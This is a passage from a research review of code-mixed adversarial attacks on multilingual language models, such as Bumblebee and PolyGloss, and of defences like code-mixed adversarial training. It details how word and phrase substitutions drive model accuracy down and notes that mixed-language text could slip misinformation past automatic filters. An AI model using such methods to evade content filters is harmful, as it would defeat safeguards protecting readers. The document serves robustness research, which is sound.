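They conclude that robustness to a language generally depended more on the amount of pre-training text than on the language's type. The figures look more like a threshold than a steady trend. Of the fourteen languages with more than 20 gigabytes, all but Vietnamese ended with accuracy between 48% and 57%, and more text brought no obvious benefit within that group. Turkish did slightly better than Russian with less than a tenth of the text. Four of the five languages with less than 6 gigabytes ended at about 42% or lower.

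Afrikaans is the exception among the languages with little text. Its closeness to Dutch and German seems to explain this better than its membership in the Indo-European family, which Tan and Joty point out is well represented in the pre-training data. Urdu and Albanian are also Indo-European, but they did much worse with four times as much text.

The accuracy loss with Vietnamese is harder to explain. Tan and Joty suggest it comes from a combination of the Latin alphabet, little shared vocabulary with English and different adjective order. Indonesian also uses the Latin alphabet and puts adjectives after nouns, yet the model kept 51% accuracy on Indonesian mixes. The attack may also have broken Vietnamese words apart. Vietnamese is written with spaces between syllables, so a program that treats each space as a word boundary may insert only part of a word. One of Bumblebee's sentences begins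 "Tất I say is true", where *tất* is the first half of *tất cả*, meaning "all".

Birshert and Artemova report that models cope better when the two languages are closer to each other. Tan and Joty's results don't fit that pattern well, since French and Spanish (50.07%) both did worse than Turkish. The difference may come from the attack as well as the model. Bumblebee's aligner works better on languages with similar word orders, and its word-order rule blocks fewer switches between them, so Bumblebee probably had more usable candidates in French than in Turkish. A fair comparison of languages would need to hold the number of candidates constant.

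XLM-R base scored 27.74% when the attack could draw on Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish, but 12.53% when it could draw on Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese. Tan and Joty think the structural similarity of the first group probably helped the model. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives some support for this, as it found that cross-lingual transfer got worse when the words in the models' pre-training text were shuffled. But the second group also contains Filipino and Vietnamese, the two languages that did the most damage on their own, so it would probably have been the more damaging group in any case.

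For Indonesian text, similarity between the languages again does not predict the order of the accuracy losses. Malay is very similar to Indonesian, but mixing it in reduced accuracy slightly more than mixing in English. Adilazuarda and colleagues think this is because Indonesian-English mixing is common on the websites that supplied the pre-training text. Another possible reason is that some of the attacked words, such as "love", were already English. The gap between English and Sundanese on emotion classification was only 0.18 points, which is too small to be strong evidence for any explanation.

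The effect of script is clearer. Tan and Joty attacked the models with Hindi in Devanagari and then with the same candidate words in Latin letters. XLM-R large's accuracy was 61.35% with Devanagari and 41.97% with Latin letters. XLM-R base fell from 48.62% to 30.01%, and mBERT from 37.70% to 23.41%. XLM-R's pre-training data included some Hindi in Latin letters, but evidently not enough to prevent the drop. Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters, and some spellings coincide with English words, such as "main", a common spelling of the Hindi for "I".

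Tan and Joty usually kept each language in its own script to avoid penalising the models unfairly, so most of their figures are for a relatively easy condition.

### Do the models only match words?

One explanation for the losses is that the models never really compared the meanings of the premise and the hypothesis. They may have learned to look for words that appear in both, a shortcut that stops working when one of the two has the word in another language.

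The idea goes back to an observation by K and colleagues. They replaced every character in English text with a different one, creating a "Fake-English" with the grammar of English but no letters in common with any other language. They then pre-trained models on Fake-English and one other language and fine-tuned them for inference in Fake-English. The model for Spanish scored 78.5% with both sentences in Fake-English and 70.9% with both in Spanish. With one sentence in each language, it scored lower than either, at 57.9% with a Fake-English premise and 61.1% with a Spanish one. Weaker Spanish alone doesn't explain this, because the mixed pairs should then have scored somewhere in between. For Hindi, the scores for mixed pairs were 45.7% and 55.6%, against 59.6% with both sentences in Hindi.

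K and colleagues offer word matching as only "one of the possible explanations" and leave it for others to test. Tan and Joty describe it as a finding about mBERT, but K and colleagues used bilingual models they had built themselves. K and colleagues' main finding is a separate one about vocabulary shared between languages. Removing all shared vocabulary between English and Spanish lowered transfer by only 1.4 points.

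Artetxe and colleagues found better evidence that shared words matter. XNLI's translators translated premises and hypotheses separately, so a word that appears in both English sentences may have two different translations. If models treat shared words as a sign of entailment, they should predict entailment too rarely in the translated sets, and XLM-R large did. It predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English examples, close to the true share of 33.3%, but for only 27.0% of the translated ones, where it predicted "neutral" too often, at 37.8%. When Artetxe and colleagues instead trained it on English sentences translated into Finnish and back, again separately, its predictions on the translated sets were almost perfectly balanced.

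This implies that code-mixed attacks should mostly change "entailment" to another label, especially "neutral". In one of the three examples that Tan and Joty print for Bumblebee, the premise is "We didn't know where they were going", and the attack changed the end of the hypothesis from "the people were traveling to" into the French "les gens allaient". XLM-R's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral", as predicted. Only one of the replaced words, "were", also occurs in the premise, so the model must have been matching related words as well as identical ones.

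In the other two examples, the prediction changes from "contradiction" to "entailment". Tan and Joty cite such changes as support for the word-matching explanation, arguing that a model that compared meanings wouldn't be so easily misled. But losing shared words should make entailment less likely, and in the aircraft example, the word "aircraft" stayed in both sentences.

Negation may explain these cases better. Artetxe and colleagues found that XLM-R large scored only 61.2% on English examples designed to mislead models that rely on negation words, compared with 67.3% on examples with misleading word overlap and 85.3% on examples with spelling errors. A model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction could lose that sign when "There are never any" is translated into Chinese, while the two mentions of aircraft still point towards entailment. The search can remove one clue and leave another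 in place. But three examples are far too few to establish this, and the faulty Arabic translation casts doubt on the one about the girl who can help. A count of how often each label changed into each other label would be a much better test, but Tan and Joty don't give one.

"Code-Mixing on Sesame Street" measures the effect of losing shared words more directly, using a version of XNLI in which the premise and hypothesis of each example are in different languages, though neither sentence is mixed. This removes nearly all shared words except names, numbers and similar items. The accuracy of XLM-R base fell from 74.06% to 66.09%, a loss of about 8 points, whereas Bumblebee lowered the same model's accuracy by more than 70 points. Losing shared words in general therefore explains only a small part of the damage, although an attacker who chooses which shared words to remove could do more harm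 than this test shows.

It is still unclear how much accuracy newer models lose when languages are mixed. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting the premise and hypothesis in different languages did not generally hurt the accuracy of six large language models. But most of those models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

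In question answering, models can also take a shortcut by matching words, because the sentence containing the answer often repeats words from the question. Tan and Joty connect their XQuAD results to earlier evidence that models trained on SQuAD-style data use this shortcut. Artetxe and colleagues saw little effect from translation on XQuAD, but that is consistent with models using the shortcut. XQuAD's translators worked on questions and paragraphs together, so they probably used the same words in both.

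The explanation can't apply to the flight requests or the Indonesian texts, because each input is a single text with nothing to match it against. The models could be relying on other familiar words. In a flight request, "from" and "to" help show which city is the departure and which the destination, and a model may not recognise their translations in the middle of an English sentence. In the Indonesian data, the attack picks the words that most support the correct label. Adilazuarda and colleagues say that most of the translations were valid and conclude that the models can't generalise to mixed text. To separate the effect of mixing from the effect of losing important words, they could have masked the same words instead of translating them. If accuracy had fallen just as far, that would have shown that the models were getting almost nothing from the translations.

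## Are the attacked sentences a fair test?

Bumblebee cut XLM-R large's accuracy on XNLI to 8%, but its sentences could draw on fifteen languages, and hardly anybody writes like that. Tan and Joty nevertheless propose such figures as an approximate lower bound on a model's accuracy when people mix languages. Birshert and Artemova make the same claim for their flight requests, although they call the bound from their word-level attack "rough" because the attack ignores context. If the claim is right, a developer with no natural code-mixed test data can at least estimate how low a model's accuracy could fall.

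### When accuracy under attack is a lower bound

The bound holds if natural sentences belong to *S*(*x*), the set of sentences the attack may build from a test example *x*, because none of them can then do more damage than the worst sentence in the set. The original label *y* must also still be right for them, and the search must find a damaging sentence whenever one exists, which a greedy search doesn't always do.

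If natural sentences lie outside the set, accuracy on them can be higher or lower than accuracy under attack. Hindi spelling shows how it could be lower. XLM-R large's accuracy was 61% under the attack with Hindi words in Devanagari, but 42% when the same words were in Latin letters. A developer whose users type Hindi in Latin letters would therefore be wrong to treat 61% as the worst case.

Translation errors that change a sentence's correct label usually do less harm to the argument. If nobody would write the resulting sentence, the attack may count a right answer as wrong, which makes the lower bound on accuracy lower than necessary but still true. The bound can fail if people do write such sentences, because a model that overlooked the change in meaning would pass the attack but get the real sentence wrong. Even a true bound can be of little use to a developer, since zero is a lower bound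 on any model's accuracy.

There is little evidence on how close the bound is. Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021) report in *BERTologiCoMix* that mBERT scored about 63 on the inference task of a Hindi-English code-mixing benchmark. Under Bumblebee's Hindi attack, mBERT's accuracy on XNLI was 38% in Devanagari and 23% in Latin letters. These results are consistent with the bound, but the texts differ, and Santy and colleagues fine-tuned their model for the code-mixed task while Tan and Joty fine-tuned theirs only on English.

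Tan and Joty support their claim with earlier work on English word endings. In that work, a system robust to adversarial changes in the endings also assigned higher probability to real dialect text with similar variation. This gives some reason to expect robustness to carry over from artificial to natural variation, but it doesn't establish a bound for either.

### Do the replacements keep the meaning?

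Tan and Joty acknowledge they can't guarantee that Bumblebee's sentences keep their meaning, because its word-alignment program is statistical. But they say PolyGloss can "mostly guarantee" the meaning of single words when it checks them against professional translations. Birshert and Artemova's word-level attack has no such check, so it could translate the "book" in "book a flight" as *Buch*, the German word for a book that people read.

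Some alignment errors matter more than others. Pairing "the" with the Chinese 的 can change a sentence's meaning because, although neither word has much meaning of its own, 的 shows which noun belongs to which. One XNLI premise describes a fund that gives up interest on its securities and instead receives interest "on the amount of the loan". Bumblebee turned the end of that phrase into "the 金额的 the loan", where 金额 means "amount". In Chinese, the words before 的 describe the words after it, so the phrase now suggests a loan of a certain amount instead of the amount of a loan.

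The Vietnamese version of the same example has a worse error. The English hypothesis is that the lending fund "doesn't get all the interest in some cases", which seems to follow from the premise. Bumblebee replaced "interest" with *lãi* (interest on a loan) in the premise, but with *sự quan tâm* (attention or concern) in the hypothesis. Somebody who knows both languages could reasonably answer "neutral" to the altered pair, because the premise isn't about how much attention the fund gets. Bumblebee takes its Vietnamese from XNLI's professional translations, so the error probably began with a translator who saw the hypothesis without the premise. PolyGloss's filter relies on the same translations, so it wouldn't catch the error.

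The search also makes mistranslations that change the correct label more common in the final sentences than among the candidates. If a mistranslation makes the original label wrong, a good model should give that label a low probability, so the search will tend to keep the mistranslation. Suppose a search tries 140 candidates, about the number needed for a sentence of ten phrases with fourteen embedded languages, and each has an independent 1% chance of changing the correct label. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^140, or about 76%. A model that understood every language perfectly could then lose most of its measured accuracy. The real error rate may be much lower, but the example shows why these errors matter more for good models than for bad ones.

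Bilingual annotators could relabel attacked sentences to measure how often the correct label changes, as they did for XNLI's translations. Neither Tan and Joty nor Birshert and Artemova report doing this, and Birshert and Artemova leave the plausibility of their sentences for future work.

### What bilingual people write instead

Tan and Joty give a small comparison with human writers. Four people who had seen only the English wrote their own code-mixed versions of XNLI examples, in French, Hindi, Chinese and Vietnamese. The table shows three versions of the hypothesis "Everything I say is true."

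| Embedded language in the attack | Bilingual writer | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Everything I say, sach hai | jo I say is true |
| Chinese | 我说的都是truth | 我说的一切 true |
| Vietnamese | Everything I say là đúng | Tất I say is true |

The Hindi and Vietnamese writers each switched languages once, after the subject (*sach hai* and *là đúng* both mean "is true"). Bumblebee replaced "everything" with a relative pronoun in the Hindi version and with half a word in the Vietnamese version. Its Chinese version is missing the verb "is".

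The French rows of the comparison are hard to use because their labels seem to be swapped. The sentences credited to a person contain impossible sequences such as "du les loan" (roughly "of the the loan"), while those credited to Bumblebee include the colloquial "Quand ça arrive" ("when that happens").

In the long premise about the lending fund, Bumblebee switched languages eleven times. The Vietnamese writer switched three times, and the Chinese writer switched nine times but in different places from Bumblebee. All the English pieces in the human version are nouns or noun phrases, such as "treasury securities" and "borrowing fund". Bumblebee's insertions include 利息从, "interest from", which isn't a complete phrase in either language.

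The Chinese writer also used Chinese grammar in all six sentences, whereas Tan and Joty's attacks always start from an English sentence. Bumblebee couldn't have built any of the six, because each one reorders or rewords the original. One contains "consider下", in which 下 softens the English verb to something like "think a little about". The Hindi writer similarly put the Hindi marker *ko* after the English noun "Americans". Bilingual speakers often give a word from one language the grammar of another, but an attack that swaps words for their translations doesn't add such markers to the English words it leaves in place.

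Four people rewrote three examples on request, which is weak evidence about spontaneous writing. But many of their sentences fall outside the attack's set, and a few clear cases are enough to show that the set doesn't cover natural mixing.

All of these writers used two languages at a time. People sometimes use more. For example, Tan and Joty reprint a speaker's directions to a church that combine Sarnami, Sranan and Dutch. For most users, though, an attack with many languages gives a lower bound on accuracy that is much too low. XLM-R base had 49% accuracy when Bumblebee could mix English only with French, 36% with French and German, and 27% with French, Spanish and Italian. For a service whose users mix French and English, 49% is the relevant figure.

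### Rules for where speakers switch

Two linguistic theories of where a switch can occur have had the most influence on programs that generate mixed text. Bhat, Choudhury and Bali (2016), in *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching*, turned both into working models for Hindi and English. Poplack's equivalence constraint allows switches only where both grammars permit them and requires each single-language fragment to be well formed in its own language. In Carol Myers-Scotton's matrix-language frame, only the grammar of the matrix language has to hold for the sentence as a whole. Grammatical words of the embedded language, such as prepositions, articles and auxiliary verbs, can appear only as part of a larger phrase.

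Bhat and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Hindi sentence "Shanivar neeras hai uss nazariye se", word for word "Saturday boring is that perspective from". Both theories accept "Shanivar neeras hai from that perspective", which switches a whole phrase. They disagree about two other versions:

- "Shanivar neeras hai that perspective se" satisfies the matrix-language frame, because an English noun phrase sits inside a Hindi structure. It breaks the equivalence constraint, because English needs "from" before the noun phrase and Hindi needs *se* after it.
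- "Shanivar neeras hai that nazariye se" satisfies the equivalence constraint but breaks the matrix-language frame, because "that" is a grammatical word inserted by itself.

The attacks often break these rules. "What sind die flights", from Birshert and Artemova, replaces an auxiliary verb and an article and leaves the noun in English. Their "kansas city para newark" replaces only a preposition. Bumblebee's narrower rule about word order would probably allow both.

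A sentence can break a rule and still be natural. Bhat and colleagues conclude that both models are "neither sound nor complete", meaning that each allows some sentences speakers would reject and excludes some they would accept. The equivalence constraint excludes "Our *sambhavna* of survival in this war is low", where *sambhavna* means "chance", although speakers accept single-word insertions of this kind. The models also need exact translations and alignments. When Bhat and colleagues tried automatic ones, even small alignment errors spoiled the output, and Bumblebee depends on the same sort of alignment.

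### The Code-Mixing Index

Researchers often describe how mixed a text is with the Code-Mixing Index, or CMI, which Amitava Das and Björn Gambäck introduced. *MUTANT* (2023), which presents a Hindi-English dataset, gives it as

$$\mathrm{CMI}=100\left[1-\frac{\max_i w_i}{n-u}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of words, *u* the number that belong to no particular language, such as names and hashtags, and *w*ᵢ the number in language *i*. If all the words are of the neutral kind, the index is zero. It is otherwise the percentage of the remaining words that are not in the most common language.

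Here is the calculation for a real Facebook post and two of PolyGloss's sentences. In the last sentence, the Greek, Arabic and German words mean "gave", "cancer" and "research".

| Sentence | Words in each language | CMI | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befitting reply to mere papa ne maaraa (real) | 5 Hindi, 2 English | 28.6 | 1 |
| He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers in his family (attacked) | 7 English, 2 Turkish, 1 Spanish | 30.0 | 3 |
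| Rockefeller έδωσε to السرطان forschung (attacked) | 1 each in Greek, English, Arabic and German | 75.0 | 3 |

The first two sentences have almost the same score, although the second is much stranger. The index doesn't depend on word order, so it can't distinguish a single switch between two phrases from several isolated insertions. Partly for this reason, *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) proposes also counting the languages and switching points.

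The Facebook post's score also depends on whether "to" is Hindi or English. It is most likely the Hindi particle *to*, which adds emphasis, because the father gives the reply rather than receiving it. A program that labeled it as the English preposition would calculate a CMI of 42.9.

The Rockefeller sentence, at least, does stand out. As *Harnessing Code Switching to Transcend the Linguistic Barrier* (2020) notes, a text that uses only two languages can't score above 50, half of the index's maximum. With *k* languages, the limit is 100(1 − 1/*k*), which is 75 for four languages and about 93 for fifteen. An attack that uses many languages can therefore produce more mixing than any bilingual text.

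### What bilingual readers accept

Pratapa and Choudhury (2021), in *Comparing Grammatical Theories of Code-Mixing*, had 59 Spanish-English bilinguals rate how natural generated sentences sounded. Some sentences followed one of the two grammatical theories, and others came from simpler methods. One of these methods picks a word from either side of each aligned pair, like Bumblebee but without phrases. Another looks up words in a dictionary, like PolyGloss but without checking the meaning.

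Sentences that followed the equivalence constraint were rated higher in 162 of 237 comparisons with the alignment method and 215 of 296 with the dictionary method. For sentences that followed the matrix-language frame, the figures were 109 of 169 and 151 of 209. Neither theory clearly did better than the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler methods, because Pratapa and Choudhury left out sentences from those methods that one of the theories would also have allowed. The outputs of the alignment method and the equivalence constraint overlapped by 54%, so the difference between typical outputs is probably smaller than these ratings suggest. When Pratapa and Choudhury relaxed the constraint to allow single-word substitutions, it did no better than the alignment method, with each rated higher in 31 comparisons.

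The raters also preferred sentences with fewer switches. Pratapa and Choudhury cite an earlier finding that real code-mixed tweets switch languages at about a tenth of the possible places. PolyGloss's sentence about the seven sisters switches at three of nine possible places.

Kodali, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, collected ratings for 16,642 Hindi-English sentences. About two thirds came from a program based on the two grammatical theories, and the rest from Twitter. Three Hindi-speaking students rated each sentence from 1 to 5. Most of the tweets scored high, even though Kodali and colleagues had damaged some by moving, deleting or retranslating words. The program's sentences were spread across the whole scale, so even a program that follows a theory of code-mixing produces many sentences that bilinguals reject. The raters agreed that "Thereafter,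 the body has been sent postmortem ke liye" (for a postmortem) was acceptable and that "The final selection will be kiya rajya sarkar ke se" was not.

CMI was almost useless for predicting the ratings. The strongest correlation for any of the simple measures was −0.2, for the number of switches in the generated sentences. Kodali and colleagues illustrate this with three ways of mixing "I conduct research on code-mixing":

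- "Main code-mixing par research karta hoon" is acceptable and has a CMI of 33.3. It keeps the English noun "research" and adds the Hindi for "do".
- "I do shodhkarya on code-mixing" is grammatical but unnatural, with a CMI of 20.
- "Main conduct research code-mixing par" is unacceptable, with a CMI of 40.

The second sentence is the sort that PolyGloss or Bumblebee might produce when they work as intended. *Shodhkarya* does mean "research", and the grammar is fine, but people who mix Hindi and English would probably just say "research". Santy and colleagues point out that real code-mixing depends on cultural and social norms as well as grammar, and that no known method can pick out the realistic sentences from all the grammatical ones. Newer work still relies on substitution. *CodeMixBench* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, includes text that GPT-4 mixed by replacing words.

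### How encoders represent real mixing

Unnatural sentences would matter less if encoders processed them the same way as natural ones. Laureano De Leon, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee (2024), in *Code-Mixed Probes Show How Pre-Trained Models Generalise On Code-Switched Text*, set out to compare the two. They collected 316 Spanish-English posts, such as "First you gotta inhalar el aire hacia los pulmones" (inhale the air into your lungs), and had bilinguals tidy up the ones they used to study grammar. They made artificial versions by replacing either random words or noun phrases. They conclude that mBERT and XLM-R generalise well to real code-mixed text, including its grammar and meaning.

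Their word counts also show that a program can easily match the amount of mixing in real text. Pooling all the sentences in each collection and leaving out words outside the two languages gives a CMI of about 39 for the real posts, 48 for random replacement and 38 for noun phrases in English sentences. A researcher using CMI alone could easily mistake the noun-phrase version for real text.

Results for Hindi-English text are less favourable. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) assembled 21,139 code-mixed sentences in Latin letters, each with an English version and a Hindi version in Devanagari. They tested whether an encoder's embeddings could be used to match a sentence to its counterpart among eleven candidates, where guessing would succeed 9% of the time. Starting from English, mBERT found the Hindi counterpart 72.3% of the time but the code-mixed one only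 55.7% of the time. Matching code-mixed sentences with Hindi was harder still. Spanish and English share an alphabet and many words, which may explain why Laureano De Leon and colleagues found fewer problems.

Mazumder and colleagues also found that the encoders relied much more on the English words in a mixed sentence than on the Hindi ones. This is another reason to doubt that attacks imitate real use. Bumblebee removes the English words whose removal raises the loss most, while a Hindi speaker often keeps English nouns that matter to the meaning, such as "research". Mazumder and colleagues didn't test artificial mixing, though, so it is still unknown how much this difference matters.

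### What an unnatural test can show

One defence of the attacks is that a stress test doesn't have to resemble normal use. Tan and Joty use code-mixing to test whether a model represents meaning independently of language. A model that did should give the same answer when a phrase is replaced with a correct translation, however odd the result looks. An unnatural sentence is therefore a valid counterexample, provided that its label is still right. The sentence about *shodhkarya* would qualify, but the one about the fund's interest would not.

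The attacks are also useful for comparing models. XLM-R large did much better than mBERT under the same Hindi attack. This is decent evidence that it handles inserted Hindi words better, even if translation errors make both models' scores too low. But the attack can't measure how often either model would fail on messages from Hindi speakers.

Naturalness matters least when somebody is trying to fool the model. Tan and Joty give the example of a person who mixes languages to get misinformation past an automatic filter. That person only needs the intended readers to understand the message. Each added language reduces the number of people who can read it, so a mixture of English and one other widely spoken language is a more realistic threat than a mixture of fifteen.

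## How are models trained on code-mixed adversarial examples?

Min-max training, which repeats the attack on every training example as the model changes, would be very slow here. MNLI, the English training set for XNLI, has 392,702 examples. At the speed of Bumblebee's attack on the XNLI test set, one pass would take three to five days, and ten passes more than a month.

Tan and Joty avoid most of this computation with code-mixed adversarial training (CAT). They use the results of earlier attacks only to find which languages do the most damage, then mix those languages into the training data at random. With two colleagues, they had already used a similar shortcut to train models on altered English word endings.

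### The CAT procedure

The program first goes through the sentences that fooled a model and counts the switched phrases from each embedded language. If *l*ᵢ is the count for language *i* and 𝕃 is the set of embedded languages, the counts become probabilities:

$$f_i=\frac{l_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{|\mathbb{L}|} l_j}$$

For each training sentence, the program draws *n* languages with these probabilities. It translates the sentence into them, aligns the words and extracts matching phrases, much as Bumblebee does. Then it replaces each English phrase with probability *ρ*, choosing among the candidate translations at random. It repeats this last step *k* times to make *k* mixed versions, which all keep the original label. The training set contains both the originals and the mixed versions.

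In natural language inference, the program draws languages separately for the premise and the hypothesis, which adds variety. According to Tan and Joty's pseudocode, it draws the languages for an example only once, so all *k* versions of it use the same ones.

Tan and Joty tested CAT on XLM-R base with *n* = 2, *ρ* = 0.5 and *k* = 9. They chose *k* to match the length of ordinary training, which had taken ten epochs, or passes through the training set. Nine mixed versions plus the original make the CAT training set ten times as large, and the model goes through it once. Each training step uses 64 examples, so the number of steps is the same either way:

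$$\frac{10\times 392{,}702}{64}\approx 61{,}360$$

Tan and Joty round this to 60,000. Their method trains the model on each example once in plain English and nine times in code-mixed form, whereas ordinary training uses the English version all ten times.

The method still takes more work overall than ordinary training, because it requires preparing the mixed sentences. Alignment is the largest part of that work. With two sentences per example and two languages per sentence, there are about 1.6 million sentence pairs to align. Using all fourteen other XNLI languages for every sentence would raise that to 11 million, which is one reason to keep *n* small.

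### A worked example

Suppose the successful attacks contain 1,000 switched phrases, of which 400 are Spanish, 300 French, 200 Swahili and 100 Hindi. CAT then draws these languages with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For the premise "My brother lost his keys on the bus yesterday and had to walk home in the rain", it draws Spanish and French. The table shows the ten phrases and two of the nine versions that the program might make.

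| English | Spanish | French | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My brother | mi hermano | mon frère | mi hermano | My brother |
| lost | perdió | a perdu | lost | a perdu |
| his keys | sus llaves | ses clés | ses clés | his keys |
| on | en | dans | on | en |
| the bus | el autobús | le bus | le bus | el autobús |
| yesterday | ayer | hier | yesterday | yesterday |
| and | y | et | y | and |
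| had to walk | tuvo que caminar | a dû marcher | had to walk | tuvo que caminar |
| home | a casa | jusqu'à la maison | home | home |
| in the rain | bajo la lluvia | sous la pluie | sous la pluie | in the rain |

With *ρ* = 0.5, the program replaces each phrase with a probability of one half, and each replacement is equally likely to be Spanish or French. On average it replaces five of the ten phrases. Version 1 has five replacements and version 2 has four. Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody lost anything yesterday". The program draws languages for it separately, perhaps Swahili and Spanish. All nine mixed pairs keep the label "contradiction".

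The actual training sentences switch languages just as often. One example in Tan and Joty's paper includes "bueno that's increíble como i used to cuando i was в college", which mixes English, Spanish and Bulgarian and switches seven times in twelve words, far more often than real code-mixed tweets do.

### Random sampling instead of a search

CAT has no inner maximisation. After counting the languages, the program doesn't check which replacements raise the model's loss, so some of the resulting sentences may be easy for the model. Tan and Joty acknowledge that the examples aren't guaranteed to be adversarial, and they rely on a large number of varied examples to compensate.

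This makes CAT closer to random data augmentation than to adversarial training in the min-max sense. *CoSDA-ML* (2020) describes a simple version of such augmentation. A program randomly picks sentences, words to replace in them, and languages for the replacements, which it takes from dictionaries. It makes new choices for every batch, so the model keeps getting different mixtures. CAT takes phrases from translations of whole sentences, which should result in fewer wrong meanings, but it prepares all its mixtures before training starts. Its only adversarial part is the weighting of the languages. Tan and Joty don't report a comparison with equal weights, so it is unclear whether the weighting makes a difference.

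The sentence about the keys has 3^10 = 59,049 versions in English, Spanish and French. If the most damaging version replaces five phrases, the chance that a single random sample matches it is (1/2)^5 × (1/4)^5, or 1 in 32,768. Nine samples raise the chance to about 1 in 3,600, so the model will almost never train on the worst version of a sentence. It may not need to, since a replacement such as *en* for "on" recurs in thousands of other examples and the model can learn it from those. But the procedure does not focus on the combinations that the model still gets wrong.

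Tan and Joty also don't update the attacks behind the language counts as the model trains. A Salesforce AI Research blog post describes a cycle in which developers retrain a model, test it on new adversarial examples and repeat until it does well enough, but in the published experiment, they train the model once. A language that hurt the model's performance a lot at the start keeps its large share of the training data even if the model quickly learns to handle it.

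Random sampling is faster than searching, and it also doesn't favour mistranslations. With the 1% error rate assumed earlier, a random version with five replacements has only about a 5% chance of containing a mistranslation that changes the correct label. A search through 140 candidates has a 76% chance of finding one and will tend to keep it. Training on the output of a strong search could therefore teach the model many wrong answers, so a full min-max version of CAT wouldn't necessarily be better without more reliable translations.

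### Language counts from the test set

The language counts appear to come from attacks on the test set. Tan and Joty take them from the successful adversarial sentences in their main experiments, which seem to have used the 5,010 test examples. They use a different name for the sentences made from the development set, which has 2,490 examples for checking a model before the final test. Information from a test set shouldn't influence training, because that can make the model look better than it is.

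This leak is small, since it contains only fourteen proportions, with no sentences or labels. It could still slightly help the CAT model on Tan and Joty's fixed adversaries, the sentences made earlier against the original model, because the training data would contain the languages in roughly the same proportions. It is unlikely to explain a difference between CAT and their main comparison, translate-train-n, which trains on whole translations into the same sampled languages.

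Using the development set would have avoided the problem with little extra work, since Tan and Joty attacked that set too. XLM-R base's accuracy fell to 4.17% on the development set and 3.53% on the test set, so the counts would probably have been similar.

### Pre-training on mixed requests

Birshert and Artemova train their flight-booking models on mixed sentences before the models learn the task. They call this adversarial pre-training, although it involves even less of an attack than CAT does. For each English request in the training data, a program has a 0.5 probability of replacing each word with its counterpart in a parallel translation. It does this separately for German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. Each language gives 4,884 sentences, or 29,304 in total. The program doesn't need a trained model or compute a loss to choose the replacements.

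Birshert and Artemova use nine tenths of these sentences to continue the encoder's pre-training, in which it fills in hidden words. The encoder learns to predict a selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). Of these, 80% are hidden, 10% are replaced with random tokens and 10% are left unchanged. To fill the gap in "what sind die ___ from las vegas to ontario", for instance, the encoder has to use both the German and the English words around it. Birshert and Artemova then train the encoder to recognise intents and slots in the unmixed requests.

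The mixed sentences have no task labels at this stage, so a bad translation can't leave a sentence with the wrong label, and no slot labels need adjusting when a replacement changes the number of words. But the model also never practises finding a departure city in a mixed request, so it has to apply what it learned from filling gaps.

It is also hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from the mixing. The pre-training sentences are flight requests, so the encoder also learns the vocabulary of air travel. Models that later train only on English requests have already been pre-trained on many of the same requests partly in the six other languages. Birshert and Artemova could have separated these effects by running the same gap-filling exercise on the seven languages without mixing them, but they don't report such a test.

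*Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building language models for code-mixed text, mentions other pre-training tasks in which a model predicts where the language switches or reconstructs a monolingual sentence from a synthetically mixed one.

### Three schedules for mixed and original text

IndoRobusta-Shot, a training method from Adilazuarda and colleagues, applies their Indonesian attack to the training data, translating the words that most affect the model's prediction. This makes it closer to a real attack than CAT, although it still doesn't search for the translations with the highest loss. The attack leaves a text unchanged if the model already misclassifies it, so the mixed data can include some ordinary Indonesian.

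They compare three schedules:

- In code-mixed-only tuning, the model trains only on the mixed texts.
- In two-step tuning, it trains on the original texts first and then on the mixed ones.
- In joint training, it trains on both sets together.

The order matters because a neural network trained on different data can lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In tests comparing the three schedules, joint training kept the highest accuracy on the original texts, while the other two generally did better on code-mixed ones. CAT resembles joint training because its training set includes the original sentences, but they make up only a tenth of the set.

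Adilazuarda and colleagues ran the adversarial training for up to 15 epochs and stopped early if the model didn't improve for five. The schedules can therefore differ in the amount of training as well as in the order of the data. Tan and Joty avoided the difference in amount by keeping the number of steps about equal.

### Changing embeddings instead of words

An encoder first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, its embedding. Researchers can change these numbers slightly, as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels, without choosing a new word. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *kk2018 at SemEval-2020 Task 9*, used this method in a competition to classify the sentiment of real Hindi-English tweets. They had 14,000 tweets for training, which is few for a model as large as XLM-R, and they hoped the changes would stop it from memorising the tweets.

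Let *v* be the embeddings of a tweet and *p*(· | *v*) the model's probabilities for positive, negative and neutral. The method starts with a small random change *d* and calculates

$$g=\nabla_{v+d}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid v)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid v+d)\big],\qquad r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The gradient *g* gives the direction in which the model's output changes fastest, and *ε* sets the size of the change *r*. Training then minimises

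$$L=L_{\mathrm{ce}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid v)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid v+r)\big]$$

where *L*_ce is the ordinary classification loss and *α*, which Liu and colleagues set to 1, is the weight of the second term. That term is large if a small change to the embeddings alters the answer a lot.

Unlike CAT, this method approximates the inner maximisation and repeats it as the model changes. It also takes little compute, because a gradient gives the harmful direction without a search through candidate words. However, it needs access to the model's parameters, and the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real word. The training makes the model less sensitive to small changes around each word's embedding, but the embedding of a translation may be much further away than *ε*.

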